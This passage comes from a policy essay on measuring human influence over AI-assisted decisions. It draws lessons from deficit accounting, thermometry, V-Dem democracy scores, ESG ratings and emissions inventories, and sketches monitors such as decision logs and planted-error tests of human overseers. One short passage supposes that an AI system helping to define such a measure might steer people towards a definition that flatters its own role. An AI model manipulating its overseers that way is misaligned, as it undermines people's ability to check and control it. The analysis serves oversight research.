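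Smaller choices of definition could matter just as much. To find out whether New Haven's business leaders also formed its social elite, Dahl compared a list of 238 business leaders and property owners with a list of 231 families who had attended the local debutante ball in any of three years. He found 24 people on both lists, about 10 per cent of the business list. Domhoff defined the social elite as members of three clubs, and business leaders as board members of connected companies or partners in the main law firms. Of his 319 business leaders, 56 per cent belonged to at least one of the clubs. Both figures could be right, and somebody with all the lists could explain the difference name by name, as an accountant would reconcile two budget totals. Neither figure measures who got their way, since members of the same club may want different things.

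The scholars never agreed on a standard measure of a city's power structure, which gives premise 4 some support. But they had little reason to agree, because Dahl could publish a study of New Haven without Hunter's approval, and neither mayors nor banks needed the result.

### The same 100 as a tax or a loan

The most radical reply to premise 4 is that the deficit is no better defined than power. Kotlikoff argues in Econlib's *Federal Deficit* that a government can report any deficit or surplus it likes, whatever policy it follows, just by choosing what to call its receipts and payments.

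Suppose the 400 the invented country collects in taxes includes 100 in pension contributions from workers, and the government will pay them 105 next year. Real pensions take decades, but one year keeps the sums short. With spending of 420, the deficit is 20. But the workers will get their money back with 5 per cent interest, so the government could call the 100 a loan. Its revenue would then be 300 and its deficit 120. It could even say that it borrowed 1,000 from the workers and gave them a grant of 900. Next year it would owe them 1,050 and collect a tax of 945 from them.

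If the rest of next year's budget balances, the accounts look like this:

| What the government calls the payments | Deficit this year | Deficit next year | Debt added over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tax of 100, then a benefit of 105 | 20 | 105 | 125 |
| A loan of 100, then repayment with interest of 5 | 120 | 5 | 125 |
| A loan of 1,000 and a grant of 900, then repayment with interest of 50 and a tax of 945 | 1,020 | Surplus of 895 | 125 |

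In every row the workers pay 100 this year and receive 105 next year. The government could make this year's deficit as large as it liked by choosing larger loans and grants, or it could report a surplus by calling the 100 a larger tax partly offset by a loan to the workers.

The argument depends on Kotlikoff's assumption that rational households and firms see through accounting labels. In *Fiscal Child Abuse*, he says that he and Green proved the argument mathematically in *On the General Relativity of Fiscal Language*, on the condition that economic outcomes don't depend on the words people use.

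That condition often fails. Calling a payment a "loan" gives the lender a legal claim, whereas a legislature can usually cut a promised benefit by passing another law. *How Is This Still a Thing?* (2014), a series on the legal blog Dorf on Law, discusses this in reply to Kotlikoff. During disputes over the federal debt limit, Republicans argued that the government could pay its bondholders first and let everyone else wait. If so, the series points out, a pension promise is apparently much "less real" than a bond. Workers who understood this would save more if they were promised a benefit than if they held a bond of the same value, so the label would change their behavior.

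Kotlikoff wants governments to report the fiscal gap instead, which compares all projected future spending with all projected revenue and is the same however the items are labelled. Shaviro (2014), in *Kotlikoff versus Baker and Krugman*, gives Kotlikoff's figure for the United States as $210 trillion, which would take an immediate and permanent 59 per cent rise in federal revenue to close. For Social Security alone, Kotlikoff's gap was $24.9 trillion with no end date and $10.6 trillion over 75 years. The objection raised on Dorf on Law is that almost 60 per cent of the larger figure was a guess about the years from 2089 onwards. Kotlikoff considers any end date arbitrary, but leaving it out makes the measure rely on forecasts that nobody alive today can check.

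Green and Kotlikoff show that there is no uniquely correct definition of the deficit. But this is a bigger problem for premise 4 than for fiscal councils, which use the definition set by accounting rules even though economic theory allows others. So the lack of a uniquely correct definition can't by itself explain why there is no standard for measuring human influence.

### Thermometers that disagreed

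Temperature is further from politics, and people learned to measure it without first agreeing on what it was. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers used "Standards kept by each particular Workman", with no agreement among them. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* quotes him in lecture notes on the book of that name by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, scientists had to decide what could count as a fixed point and how to compare instruments.

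A fixed point is something that always happens at the same temperature, such as the melting of ice. Even these took work to establish, because water can become hotter than its usual boiling point without boiling. Once makers had two fixed points, they could mark them 0 and 100 and divide the space between into equal degrees. But thermometers filled with different liquids then gave different readings, as figures from Chang in the NYU notes show:

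| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

One needs to know the true temperature to find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms, but measuring that temperature requires a thermometer one already trusts. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. The responses listed in the notes include treating each type of thermometer as measuring a different quantity, choosing one by convention, choosing whichever makes the laws of physics simplest, and insisting that only one can be right. People who argue about Britain's measures of debt have much the same options.

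Scientists escaped the circle gradually, through what Chang calls epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast explains this as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it. People used a rough thermometer to find regularities, used the regularities to build a better thermometer, and used the better one to find errors in the first. If influence works the same way, it is a mistake to wait for a definition before measuring it.

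The managers of the benefits office could create a fixed point for influence. For 50 applications, they would let the officer review the AI's drafts as usual but secretly discard her changes, and they would send out no decisions until someone else had checked them. Her influence on those 50 results would be zero, whatever she did. The share of decisions she signed would still be 100 per cent, so it fails as a measure of influence, like a thermometer that shows 30 degrees in melting ice. A count of the changes she entered would also fail if she entered any. A count of the results that came out differently because of her would correctly be zero.

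She could decide another 50 applications alone, with no draft, and this might serve as the upper fixed point. It is less secure than the lower one because she may be following her manager's wishes, and on Lukes's third view somebody may have shaped what she thinks a good decision is. People could therefore agree on what counts as no influence but disagree about what counts as full influence. As with the thermometers, they could also agree on both and disagree about everything in between. Managers can reduce one officer's influence to zero for an afternoon, but nobody can do that to a country to calibrate a measure of its politics.

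In these readings, the three liquids at least showed the same bath as the hotter of the two. Measures of influence may move in opposite directions, since correct decisions can rise while caught errors fall. But rival measures of the deficit have done this too. Between fiscal 1965 and 1966, the American administrative deficit shrank while the surplus in the national income accounts almost disappeared.

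### Money, records and people who need the figure

Disagreements about deficits therefore involve values, just as disagreements about influence do. In 1967 an American commission agreed on a single measure of the deficit, even though its members' reasons were partly about how much tax people ought to pay. The two kinds of disagreement differ in three ways that are more practical.

First, deficits have a common unit. A bridge, a pension and a warship each have a cost in money, so statisticians can add them up and critics can subtract the ones they would leave out. There is no comparable way to add an officer's 20 changed drafts to a legislature's rejection of one bill. Counting bits, as empowerment does, gives a choice of ringtone the same weight as a choice of tax system. Prices supply the weights for most items in a budget, but nobody buys and sells influence over housing decisions in a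 way that would reveal its value. If people did, many would object to using those prices.

People can still disagree about a deficit measured in money, because the value of a student loan, for example, depends on a forecast of graduates' earnings. But they can state in pounds how much the difference between their forecasts matters. People usually can't put a similar figure on a disagreement about whether agenda control matters more than voting.

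Fiscal statisticians also work mostly from records that people made for other reasons. A tax office records payments to collect tax, and a builder sends the government an invoice to get paid. Both sides of a payment usually keep a record, so auditors can compare the two. Some evidence of influence also comes from records made for other reasons, such as software logs that store each draft and edit. But only special tests, such as the managers' planted errors, can fill the gaps in these logs, and people may behave differently if they know they are being tested.

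Finally, some people need deficit or debt figures to do business. Investors want to know what a government owes before they lend to it, and countries that share a currency want to know about each other's borrowing. Even a mediocre definition can help them, because they can use it to compare borrowers and adjust for its faults. A government that dislikes its figures has a reason to keep publishing them, since lenders may charge more if it stops. So far, no comparable group needs a figure for human influence to make a deal, and an AI company that rejects a proposed measure can still sell its product.

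This need also helps explain why budget officials agreed on a standard while the scholars who studied city power did not. Both groups disagreed about values and definitions, but the scholars lost little by continuing to disagree. Their failure to produce a standard is therefore weak evidence of what people with a practical need for one could achieve.

Disagreement about influence may also differ in kind from disagreement about deficits in one respect. If Lukes is right that shaping people's wants is a form of power, people might accept a measure of influence because of the very influence they were trying to measure. An AI system that helped to write the definition, or advised most of the people who voted on it, might steer those people towards a definition that made their own role look large. Ministers can also persuade the public to prefer a flattering measure of the deficit, but that measure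 isn't meant to show how far ministers have shaped public opinion. This difference doesn't make agreement about influence less likely, and could make it dangerously easy. It is a reason to be more suspicious of an agreed standard for influence than of one for debt.

Premise 4 may well be right that nobody should expect a general standard for human influence soon, but its explanation is mostly wrong. The larger obstacles are that people have no accepted way to weigh one kind of influence against another, few suitable records, and little commercial need to agree. These obstacles are smaller for a single type of decision, such as housing support, where a test can supply the records and nobody has to weigh the result against influence over a parliament.

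## Monitors that report on quantities still in dispute

A general standard for human influence may take a long time to develop, but that matters less if premise 5 is false and a monitor can work without one. Monitors already report on things that people define differently, such as how democratic a country is or how sustainable a company is.

Whether these monitors work depends on what people want from them. At the least, a monitor has to keep publishing. It is more valuable if people use its figures to make decisions. Some monitors can also settle disputes, because people who disagreed beforehand accept the figure. And sometimes a law or contract requires somebody to act when the figure crosses a set threshold.

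### How V-Dem scores democracy

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, scores how democratic 179 countries are each year. Its researchers write in *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) that democracy has no agreed meaning beyond a vague notion of rule by the people, a point for which they cite Gallie.

V-Dem therefore publishes five indices. The electoral index covers free and fair elections and the freedoms they depend on. Each of the other four combines it with one more principle: checks on government and individual rights, participation, reasoned public debate, or equality. The researchers also identified majority rule and consensus with minorities as principles, but found no defensible way to measure either fully.

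Most of the raw data are expert judgements. V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for each question about a country, and normally wants at least three to be citizens or permanent residents. The experts mostly answer narrow questions, such as how much violence between civilians accompanied an election, from 0 for widespread violence to 4 for none.

Two experts may judge the same situation differently, one answering "somewhat" and the other "not really", so V-Dem uses a statistical model to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is, rather than simply averaging their answers. The model can estimate this because some experts rate several countries and many rate the same short descriptions of imaginary cases. If an expert gives an imaginary election a 1 where most others give it a 2, the model will tend to treat her 1 for her own country as closer to their 2. V-Dem publishes a best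 estimate and a range of uncertainty, which is generally wider where the experts disagree.

The electoral index combines five components, each scored from 0 to 1. It is the mean of their weighted average and their product. In the weighted average, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression count for a quarter each, and suffrage and elected officials for an eighth each.

Suppose the invented country scores 1 for suffrage and elected officials and 0.8 for the rest. The average is 0.85 and the product 0.51, so the index is 0.68. If the score for clean elections then drops to 0.2, the average falls only to 0.70, but the product falls to 0.13 and the index to 0.41. Multiplying the scores makes sense if a free press can't make up for rigged elections, and averaging them makes sense if it partly can. V-Dem's researchers thought both views were valid and gave them equal weight.

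Each of the other four indices uses the electoral index, P, and a score for the additional component, C:

index = 0.25 P^1.585 + 0.25 C + 0.5 P^1.585 C

The researchers chose the exponent so that a country with 0.5 for elections and a perfect 1 for the other component would score 0.5. Before its elections got worse, the invented country would have scored 0.61 for liberal democracy with 0.9 for rights and checks, but 0.34 for participatory democracy with 0.4 for participation. Someone who thinks democracy requires constant participation can use the lower figure without first persuading anyone that the higher one is wrong.

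The exact formula makes little difference. The electoral index has a correlation of 0.94 to 0.99 with versions that use only the average, only the product or different weights, because countries that do well on one component usually do well on the others. The experts' answers are more open to dispute than the formula.

### Whether the world is becoming less democratic

V-Dem's democracy scores show a global decline over roughly the past decade. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Little and Meng looked for the same decline in facts that can be recorded without much judgement, and found little sign of it. Governing parties were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders tried to evade a term limit in 60 of the 234 cases where one applied, with no clear trend. Governments were jailing more journalists, but killings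 of journalists had fallen since about 2008. Little and Meng's simple index of 12 indicators was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been.

Little and Meng considered two explanations for the gap. Leaders might have turned to subtler methods that don't show up in election results. Or experts might have become harsher, perhaps because of alarming news coverage, in which case scores could fall even if countries hadn't changed. They thought harsher scoring explained at least part of the gap but couldn't rule out the subtler methods.

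Knutsen, Marquardt and eight other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They objected that many of the 12 indicators set a very low bar. On a seven-point scale of competition for seats in the legislature, the bottom five points all describe cases where opposition parties won no seats, so a government could do democracy a lot of harm and keep its top score. They also pointed out that an indicator can be easy to agree on and still be useless, such as whether a country has "Democratic" in its name, as North Korea does.

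They then looked for signs that the experts had grown more pessimistic. General pessimism should have lowered scores almost everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 the electoral index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100. More pessimistic experts should also have lowered their old ratings, which V-Dem allows them to revise. Fewer than 1.4 per cent of the experts had changed any, and their changes were not systematically downward.

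Knutsen and colleagues conceded that the model probably couldn't correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at the same time. It estimates each expert's strictness largely by comparison with the others. An office that asked experts to rate human influence could have the same problem if they all became more lenient. They might gradually get used to AI systems making decisions, and rate an institution as highly as before even though people's influence over it had shrunk.

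In their response, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng noted that nobody had disputed their finding about electoral competition and that none of the tests directly addressed a bias that changes over time. They also doubted that scholars would ever agree on how much a definition of democracy should cover.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct test in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, which reports a survey of 334 V-Dem experts. Of these experts, 88 per cent thought that global democracy had declined. About half, chosen at random, answered a question about the global trend before one about their own country. That group rated their country's democratic trend at 0.31 on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), against 0.35 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also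 more pessimistic about whether their country's restaurants were improving, at 0.63 against 0.71, and this difference was statistically significant.

The researchers concluded that experts can distinguish global from local trends in democracy. That may be right, but the result for democracy was imprecise: it is compatible with anything from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so the effect could have been as large as the one on restaurants. Changing the order of two questions is also a much weaker influence than years of alarming news.

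Even people who accept V-Dem's scores can describe the trend differently. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. They estimate that democracy has fallen to its 1978 level for the average person, but only to its 1995 level for the average country, because the country average gives India no more weight than Timor-Leste. V-Dem's Steering Committee, commenting on the same data, emphasised that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. Both can be true because a minority of countries can contain a large share of the world's people. The report carries a disclaimer that its views are not V-Dem's official position.

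The size of a single country's decline also depends on the definition. Between 2024 and 2025 the United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on the liberal index but only from 0.84 to 0.74 on the electoral one. One reason the electoral index fell less is that V-Dem rates election-specific matters only in election years, so the American scores on those matters for 2025 still reflect the 2024 elections.

V-Dem has survived more than a decade of such arguments. Coppedge and colleagues keep its experts' names secret partly because international assessments use the data in ways that could affect a country's status, which gives some governments a reason to interfere. The scores have made the argument over whether the world is becoming less democratic more precise, but they haven't settled it. Both sides now accept that electoral competition has held up on average and that some countries have become less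 democratic, but they disagree about the less visible changes.

### Six ratings of one company

Many investors buy ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. An earlier version of the study covered five raters and found an average correlation of 0.61 between their ratings, according to MIT Sloan. At that correlation, one rater's scores statistically account for only about 37 per cent of the variation in another's. Rating agencies agree much more closely on credit ratings, which assess whether a borrower will repay.

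Raters can differ in scope, as when one counts a company's political lobbying and another ignores it. They can also measure the same thing differently, with one judging labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Or they can give the same results different weights. Berg and colleagues attributed 56 per cent of the divergence to measurement, 38 per cent to scope and 6 per cent to weights.

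These shares matter for premise 4, which attributes the lack of a standard to disagreement about values. Values clearly affect weights, and they affect scope too, since leaving out lobbying amounts to giving it zero weight. But more than half of the divergence arose when raters tried to assess the same thing. Some of it came from a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall opinion of a company influences the marks it gives that company in particular categories. This resembles the bias that Little and Meng suspect in democracy experts, except that it concerns one company at a time.

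Newer disclosure standards could reduce the disagreement about measurement. In June 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board, a sister body of the one that writes international accounting standards, issued a general standard and one on climate. The climate standard requires companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, including material ones from their suppliers and customers. Companies have to follow these standards only where a government or regulator has adopted them. In those places, two raters can start from the same emissions figure instead of each estimating it.

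The raters still decide what to include and how many points a company should lose for each tonne of carbon it emits. Standard-setters also disagree about what disclosure is for. The international standards focus on matters that could affect a company's prospects, while the EU's rules also cover the company's effects on people and the environment. A factory that pollutes a river at no cost to itself could therefore have to report the pollution under the EU's rules but not under the international standards.

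Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, an article that shares the study's title, welcomes standard disclosures but expects the ratings to keep diverging because there is no single measurable outcome to check them against. Credit raters who use different methods can all learn that they were wrong when a borrower repays or defaults, but no comparable event shows that a company wasn't sustainable. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings themselves, because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate and would discourage research into better ones. They also found that the scores contain useful information despite the disagreement, especially about how they relate to stock returns.

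Disagreement among raters hasn't stopped investors from using ESG ratings. MIT Sloan reported that the share of invested assets relying on them in some way had risen by 34 per cent since 2016. The ratings can't settle an argument about a company, because its managers can cite whichever rater scores it highest. But a rating can still force investors to act. In May 2022 S&P removed Tesla from its S&P 500 ESG Index, so funds that tracked the index had to sell their Tesla shares, regardless of how other raters scored the company.

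### How governments agreed to count emissions

Climate policy went further towards a shared standard. When governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, they disagreed about how fast the planet would warm, who was responsible and who should pay. They still promised to publish inventories of their emissions, using comparable methods they would agree on later. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, produced guidelines for these inventories in the mid-1990s and has revised them since.

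Compilers can follow these guidelines without knowing how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide will do. They multiply the amount of an activity, such as the tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, which is the gas released per unit of that activity. Countries with poor data can use default factors, while others use their own. When a factor improves, compilers also recalculate earlier years to keep the figures comparable.

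Adding different gases together required a more arbitrary choice. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down much sooner, so its relative importance depends on the period over which the two gases are compared. Governments chose 100 years, so a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide under the reporting rules for the Paris Agreement. Over 20 years, it would count as about 84.

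Suppose the invented country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane. Its total is 128 million tonnes over the longer period and 184 million over the shorter one. Halving its methane would cut those totals by 11 per cent and 23 per cent respectively, and the difference could decide whether it was worth regulating farms. Both conversion rates come from physics, but physics can't determine how much people should care about the next 20 years compared with the rest of the century. Governments still settled on one rate, and anyone who prefers the other can recalculate the total.

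Governments never agreed on which country was responsible for fuel used in international flights and shipping, so inventories leave it out of national totals but list it separately, which at least lets readers see what is missing.

Inventories also count emissions in the country where they occur, and people still dispute whether they should. If the invented country closes a steelworks that emitted 10 million tonnes a year and imports the same steel from a plant that emits 12 million, its inventory falls by 10 million although global emissions rise by 2 million. Counting by consumption would add the emissions from making imports and subtract those from making exports. The country's total would then rise by 2 million, if it used all the steel itself.

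Supporters of counting emissions by consumption argue that people who use steel share responsibility for the pollution from making it, and that rich countries otherwise look cleaner by importing what they used to make. Supporters of counting emissions where they happen argue that a government can regulate a steelworks at home but not one abroad. It also has better records of the domestic plant, while consumption figures depend on models that trace goods through world trade.

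### What the Climate Change Committee can do with the count

The UK publishes both counts, and the consumption figures are considerably higher. But its legal limits, five-year caps called carbon budgets, apply to emissions counted in line with international reporting practice. The independent Climate Change Committee advises on the caps and has a statutory duty to monitor the government's progress towards meeting them, as its *Mitigation Monitoring Framework* explains.

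The Climate Change Committee's latest annual review, *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), went to Parliament in June. According to *Climate Change Committee urges faster electrification in latest progress report* (2026), an article from the British clean-transport partnership Zemo, emissions fell by 1.8 per cent in 2025 and the UK was on track for its fourth and fifth carbon budgets, which run to 2032. The Committee also thought the country wasn't electrifying fast enough.

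These conclusions depend on the shared standard to different degrees. The 1.8 per cent figure comes from the agreed way of counting. Judging whether the country is on track also requires a forecast, and "fast enough" depends on the Committee's own view of the best route. A minister can therefore reject the advice on electrification without disputing the emissions figures. Similarly, a critic can think Britain has moved its pollution abroad and still agree that it met a particular carbon budget.

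The budgets also create duties under the Climate Change Act 2008. Ministers must keep emissions within each budget and answer the Committee's annual report in Parliament. If they miss a budget, they must publish proposals for making up the excess later. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting the budgets didn't satisfy the Act. Parliament had already chosen how to count emissions, so the judges didn't have to decide whether emissions from making steel belong to the country that makes it or the one that uses it.

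### Which functions need a shared standard

| Monitor | Survives | People use it | Settles disputes | Triggers a duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Yes | Yes, in research and international assessments | Seldom | Not by itself |
| ESG raters | Yes | Yes, in investment | No | Yes, where a fund's rules depend on one rater |
| Climate Change Committee | Yes | Yes, in Parliament | Yes, on whether emissions met a budget | Yes, by law |

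If "function" in premise 5 means only to survive and be useful, the premise is false, because V-Dem and the ESG raters do both without a shared standard. An office that published several measures of human influence could probably do the same if it explained what each measure covered.

Settling a dispute is harder, because people who use different definitions won't accept the same figure as the answer unless a later event proves one of them wrong, as a default can for credit raters. Human influence has no such event, so premise 5 is close to true for settling disputes. Even a shared standard settles only the question it covers. For example, it can show that Britain met a carbon budget, but not that the budget was strict enough.

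A duty needs a definition fixed in advance, but not everybody has to accept it. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, has used ratings of political freedom from Freedom House, an American organisation, to help decide which countries qualify for its grants. A government that considers the ratings unfair can't substitute its own. The agency can impose its choice of definition because it controls the money.

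A legislature could do the same for human influence, for example by requiring a ministry to review any AI system whose human overseers catch fewer than half of the errors planted to test them. The ministry would have to comply even if it thought the test was a poor measure of influence. But a later majority that disliked the results could change the test, much as the US Senate switched baselines in 2025. A legislature could create such a duty without wider agreement, but wider agreement would make it harder to remove.

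## How a standard for human influence could be made, and the risks of fixing one early

A government could set a standard for human influence by law. Alternatively, a monitoring office could publish several measures side by side, start with a few kinds of decision that leave good records, or take its definitions from a separate body. A government could combine these approaches, but each has drawbacks and limits what the office could include in its first annual report.

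### Several measures that reconcile

Rival measures are most useful when readers can see why they differ. *Government Finance Indicators* (Ynesta, Van de Ven and colleagues, 2013), an OECD paper, compares three definitions of government debt by what each one counts, how it values bonds and whether it leaves out what one part of government owes another. The choice can make a large difference. In 2011 the Japanese government owed 228% of GDP before subtracting its financial assets and 119% afterwards. Those assets were worth 109% of GDP, and anyone who knows that can convert one figure into the other.

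An office could do something similar for human influence if it took its measures from a single log of decisions. Suppose the invented country's tax office handles 10,000 refund claims a year, and an AI system recommends a decision on each:

| Step | Claims |
|---|---|
| An official signed the decision | 10,000 |
| Less: signed in a batch, without opening the file | −6,000 |
| An official opened the file | 4,000 |
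| Less: saw the AI's recommendation before recording a view | −3,000 |
| An official recorded a view first | 1,000 |
| Less: agreed with the AI | −900 |
| An official disagreed with the AI | 100 |
| Less: gave way to the AI | −60 |
| The official's view prevailed | 40 |

Asking officials for their own view first has a precedent. Boudreaux told RAND that he sets out his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

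In its first report, the office could state that people signed every decision, opened 40 per cent of the files and got their way in 40 of the 100 recorded disagreements. If a minister quoted the 10,000 signed decisions and a critic quoted the 40 disagreements, they could trace the difference line by line. The 40 is a minimum, because nobody knows what officials would have decided unprompted in the other 9,000 cases. The office couldn't say whether people had enough influence. It also couldn't include results from a survey or a test with planted errors in the table, because those results don't come from the log.

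The main drawback is that the office couldn't give a single verdict, and politicians could quote whichever measure suited them, as American senators did in 1965 with three different figures for the deficit. Where measures don't reconcile, the office could at least label their weaknesses. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* does this for signs that automation is transforming the economy. For example, it marks the ratio of capital to output as ambiguous in direction.

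*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard inspired by the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, gathers metrics of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, along with recent news. But AI's influence can grow without people's influence shrinking. Boudreaux, for example, told RAND that in many ways his own agency had grown with AI. Metrics of AI's influence alone don't measure what people can still decide, refuse or undo.

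### Decisions that leave a record

The tax office can keep its log because everybody knows what counts as one refund decision. Decisions on visas, building permits and welfare benefits are similarly easy to count. A monitoring office could start with a few such areas and examine a random sample of decisions in each.

Its first report could compare regions and show where officials seldom disagreed with the AI, and later reports could show trends. It couldn't combine refunds and visas into a national score without deciding how many refunds one visa is worth. It would also have nothing to report about how parliament makes laws.

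Routine decisions leave good records, but people may be losing most of their influence over other kinds of decisions. The office might publish reassuring figures on tax refunds for years while cabinet ministers let AI systems choose their priorities. It could reduce this risk by listing the domains it doesn't cover, much as climate inventories list fuel used in international flights separately.

The "agency audits" that RAND is developing would complement such an office. Developers and governments already assess whether a new AI model could help with a cyberattack or increase biological risks. Boudreaux told RAND in June 2026 that there had been no way to assess how a model would affect human agency in different decision-making settings. The audits are supposed to assess this for each new model, and governments, companies or researchers could use them.

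An audit of this kind would be a forecast about a model, while the office would report what had happened in an institution. The two could easily differ, because officials who have ten minutes for each case might keep control while using a model that would in effect take over if they had only one minute.

Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to assess their ability to take decisions back from AI. This ability depends on keeping human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means for people to deliberate. In the tax office, a simple indicator would be the number of officials who had decided claims without AI in the past year, though it wouldn't show how well they had decided them.

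### A definition written into law

Legislators could count a tax claim as decided by a person only if an official opened the file, recorded a view before seeing the AI's recommendation and could change the result without anyone's permission. At most 1,000 of the 10,000 refunds would qualify, so the office could report that people had decided no more than 10 per cent of them. A court could check whether the office had applied the law correctly. If the law required only that an official open the file, the figure would be 40 per cent, and the office couldn't claim that either figure was the true one.

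This route is fast, since it takes only a vote. But the majority writing the definition usually also supports the government that the office will judge. Canada's definition of capital investment and the US Senate's choice of baseline show how a majority can use that power. The law could limit the damage by requiring the office to publish the old measure alongside any new one for several years, so that ministers couldn't hide the effect of changing the official measure.

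### A separate body for definitions

Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer proposed that independent experts should decide which spending counts as capital. A similar group could define human influence and rule on hard cases, such as whether an official who always follows an AI adviser has decided anything. The monitoring office would then report results under rules that neither it nor the ministers had chosen, though it still couldn't claim that everyone accepted those rules.

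The first report would probably be late. The 2025 SNA took five years, even though its drafters had earlier editions to build on. Many of the people who understand AI systems best work for the companies that sell them, so the body would have to choose between experts with a financial interest and experts who know less.

A 2025 proposal for an AI Power Disparity Index shows how much such a body would have to decide. The proposal starts with power, a broad concept that scholars define in different ways, and narrows it by using a definition of influence from a textbook by Robert Dahl and a colleague. On this definition, some human actors influence others when what they want affects what the others do, or are inclined to do, in the direction they want.

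The next step is to divide influence into dimensions. Suppose a technology company wants a university to study a particular topic:

- The company's bases are the resources it can use, such as money and data.
- Its means are how it uses them, for example by paying for research.
- The scope is what it can affect, here the choice of research topics.
- The degree is how much more likely the university becomes to choose the topic.
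- There are also costs, to the company of exerting influence and to the university of complying or refusing.

Experts would choose indicators only after that. They might, for example, count an organisation's press releases to measure its attempts to influence the political agenda, though the designers concede that this doesn't fully capture whether those attempts succeed. The index therefore loses some of the original idea at each step, and a critic can object to any step.

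The designers propose at least four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each can have power over the other three, which makes 12 relationships. Each relationship has six entries, counting the two costs separately, so the full profile has 72 entries. The designers warn that the dimensions may not be comparable.

The index would measure the power of human groups over each other, and its designers explicitly leave aside the power of algorithms themselves. It should rise if the technology sector gained power over government, but it might not move if all four groups gradually left their decisions to AI systems. Under the definition, an AI system that changed what legislators considered would have no influence if no person wanted that change.

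The designers recommend choosing the details with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and answer again until their answers are stable. Without anonymity, an employee of a small charity might defer to a famous professor. A national body could use the same method, but the experts may still disagree once their answers are stable, and they can't make a government or a company accept their conclusions. The proposal completes only the first of the ten steps that a standard handbook recommends for building an index.

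### AI's share of GDP in the new national accounts

"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and other capital. The 2025 SNA covers AI but doesn't provide this figure, because it keeps the basic theoretical framework of the 2008 edition, according to the UN, and treats an AI system as an asset that somebody owns.

The UN's *Chapter 22*, a draft of the SNA's new chapter on digitalisation, classifies AI systems as a special type of software. It encourages countries to report AI separately within software but doesn't require them to. A robot with AI in it counts as equipment, and statisticians should usually record training data separately from the AI. When somebody objected during the consultation that the draft didn't explain AI services, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts proposed adding a few words about them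 to the section on cloud computing.

Even perfect records of AI production wouldn't show how much of the economy's work AI was doing. Suppose an insurance company in the invented country has sales of 100 and buys nothing from other firms. It then replaces most of its staff with an AI service that costs 10 a year:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's wages | 70 | 20 |
| Insurer's profit | 30 | 70 |
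| Paid to the AI company | 0 | 10 |
| Total GDP | 100 | 100 |

If the AI company also buys nothing from others, it produces 10 per cent of GDP, but its AI does work that people used to be paid 50 to do. The insurer keeps the other 40 as profit, which the accounts don't attribute to AI. If the insurer instead paid 10 for a licence lasting several years, the payment would count as investment, and GDP that year would be 110. In either case, the accounts wouldn't show whether the insurer's managers still directed the AI or could do without it.

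Falling prices make AI's share of GDP harder to interpret. The Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE 2026) estimates that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 per cent of American GDP. The sector's quality-adjusted output was growing by roughly 2,600 per cent a year, or 27-fold. If the price of a given amount of AI work fell by 96 per cent in the same year, spending on AI would barely change. AI's share of GDP could therefore stay small while AI took over a great deal of work.

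Several researchers are trying to bring the scattered figures together. In the Bank of Canada working paper *Measuring the AI economy* (2026), Korinek and McKelvey propose an "AI GDP" that treats the sector as a whole. The OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimates how much of the EU's investment goes to AI. It does this by applying coefficients based on patents, academic programmes and the workforce to national accounts data. PIIE wants statistical agencies to start building AI satellite accounts, which are extra tables that cover one topic in more detail than the main accounts.

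These figures would help a monitor see how large the AI industry is. But Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, write that little is known even about the production of AI. The bureau's director, Arora (2026), lists AI's effects on workers and productivity among the issues statistical agencies are still grappling with. With extra work, the new SNA could therefore support an estimate of AI production as a share of GDP, but it can't supply a share that measures how much influence humans have lost.

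### What headline figures did to public finance

The history of deficit and debt figures gives some reason to delay a standard for human influence. Ynesta and colleagues credit the EU's focus on the two figures with making them more reliable, transparent and comparable. But they also found that this focus encouraged governments to look for "grey areas" in the rules.

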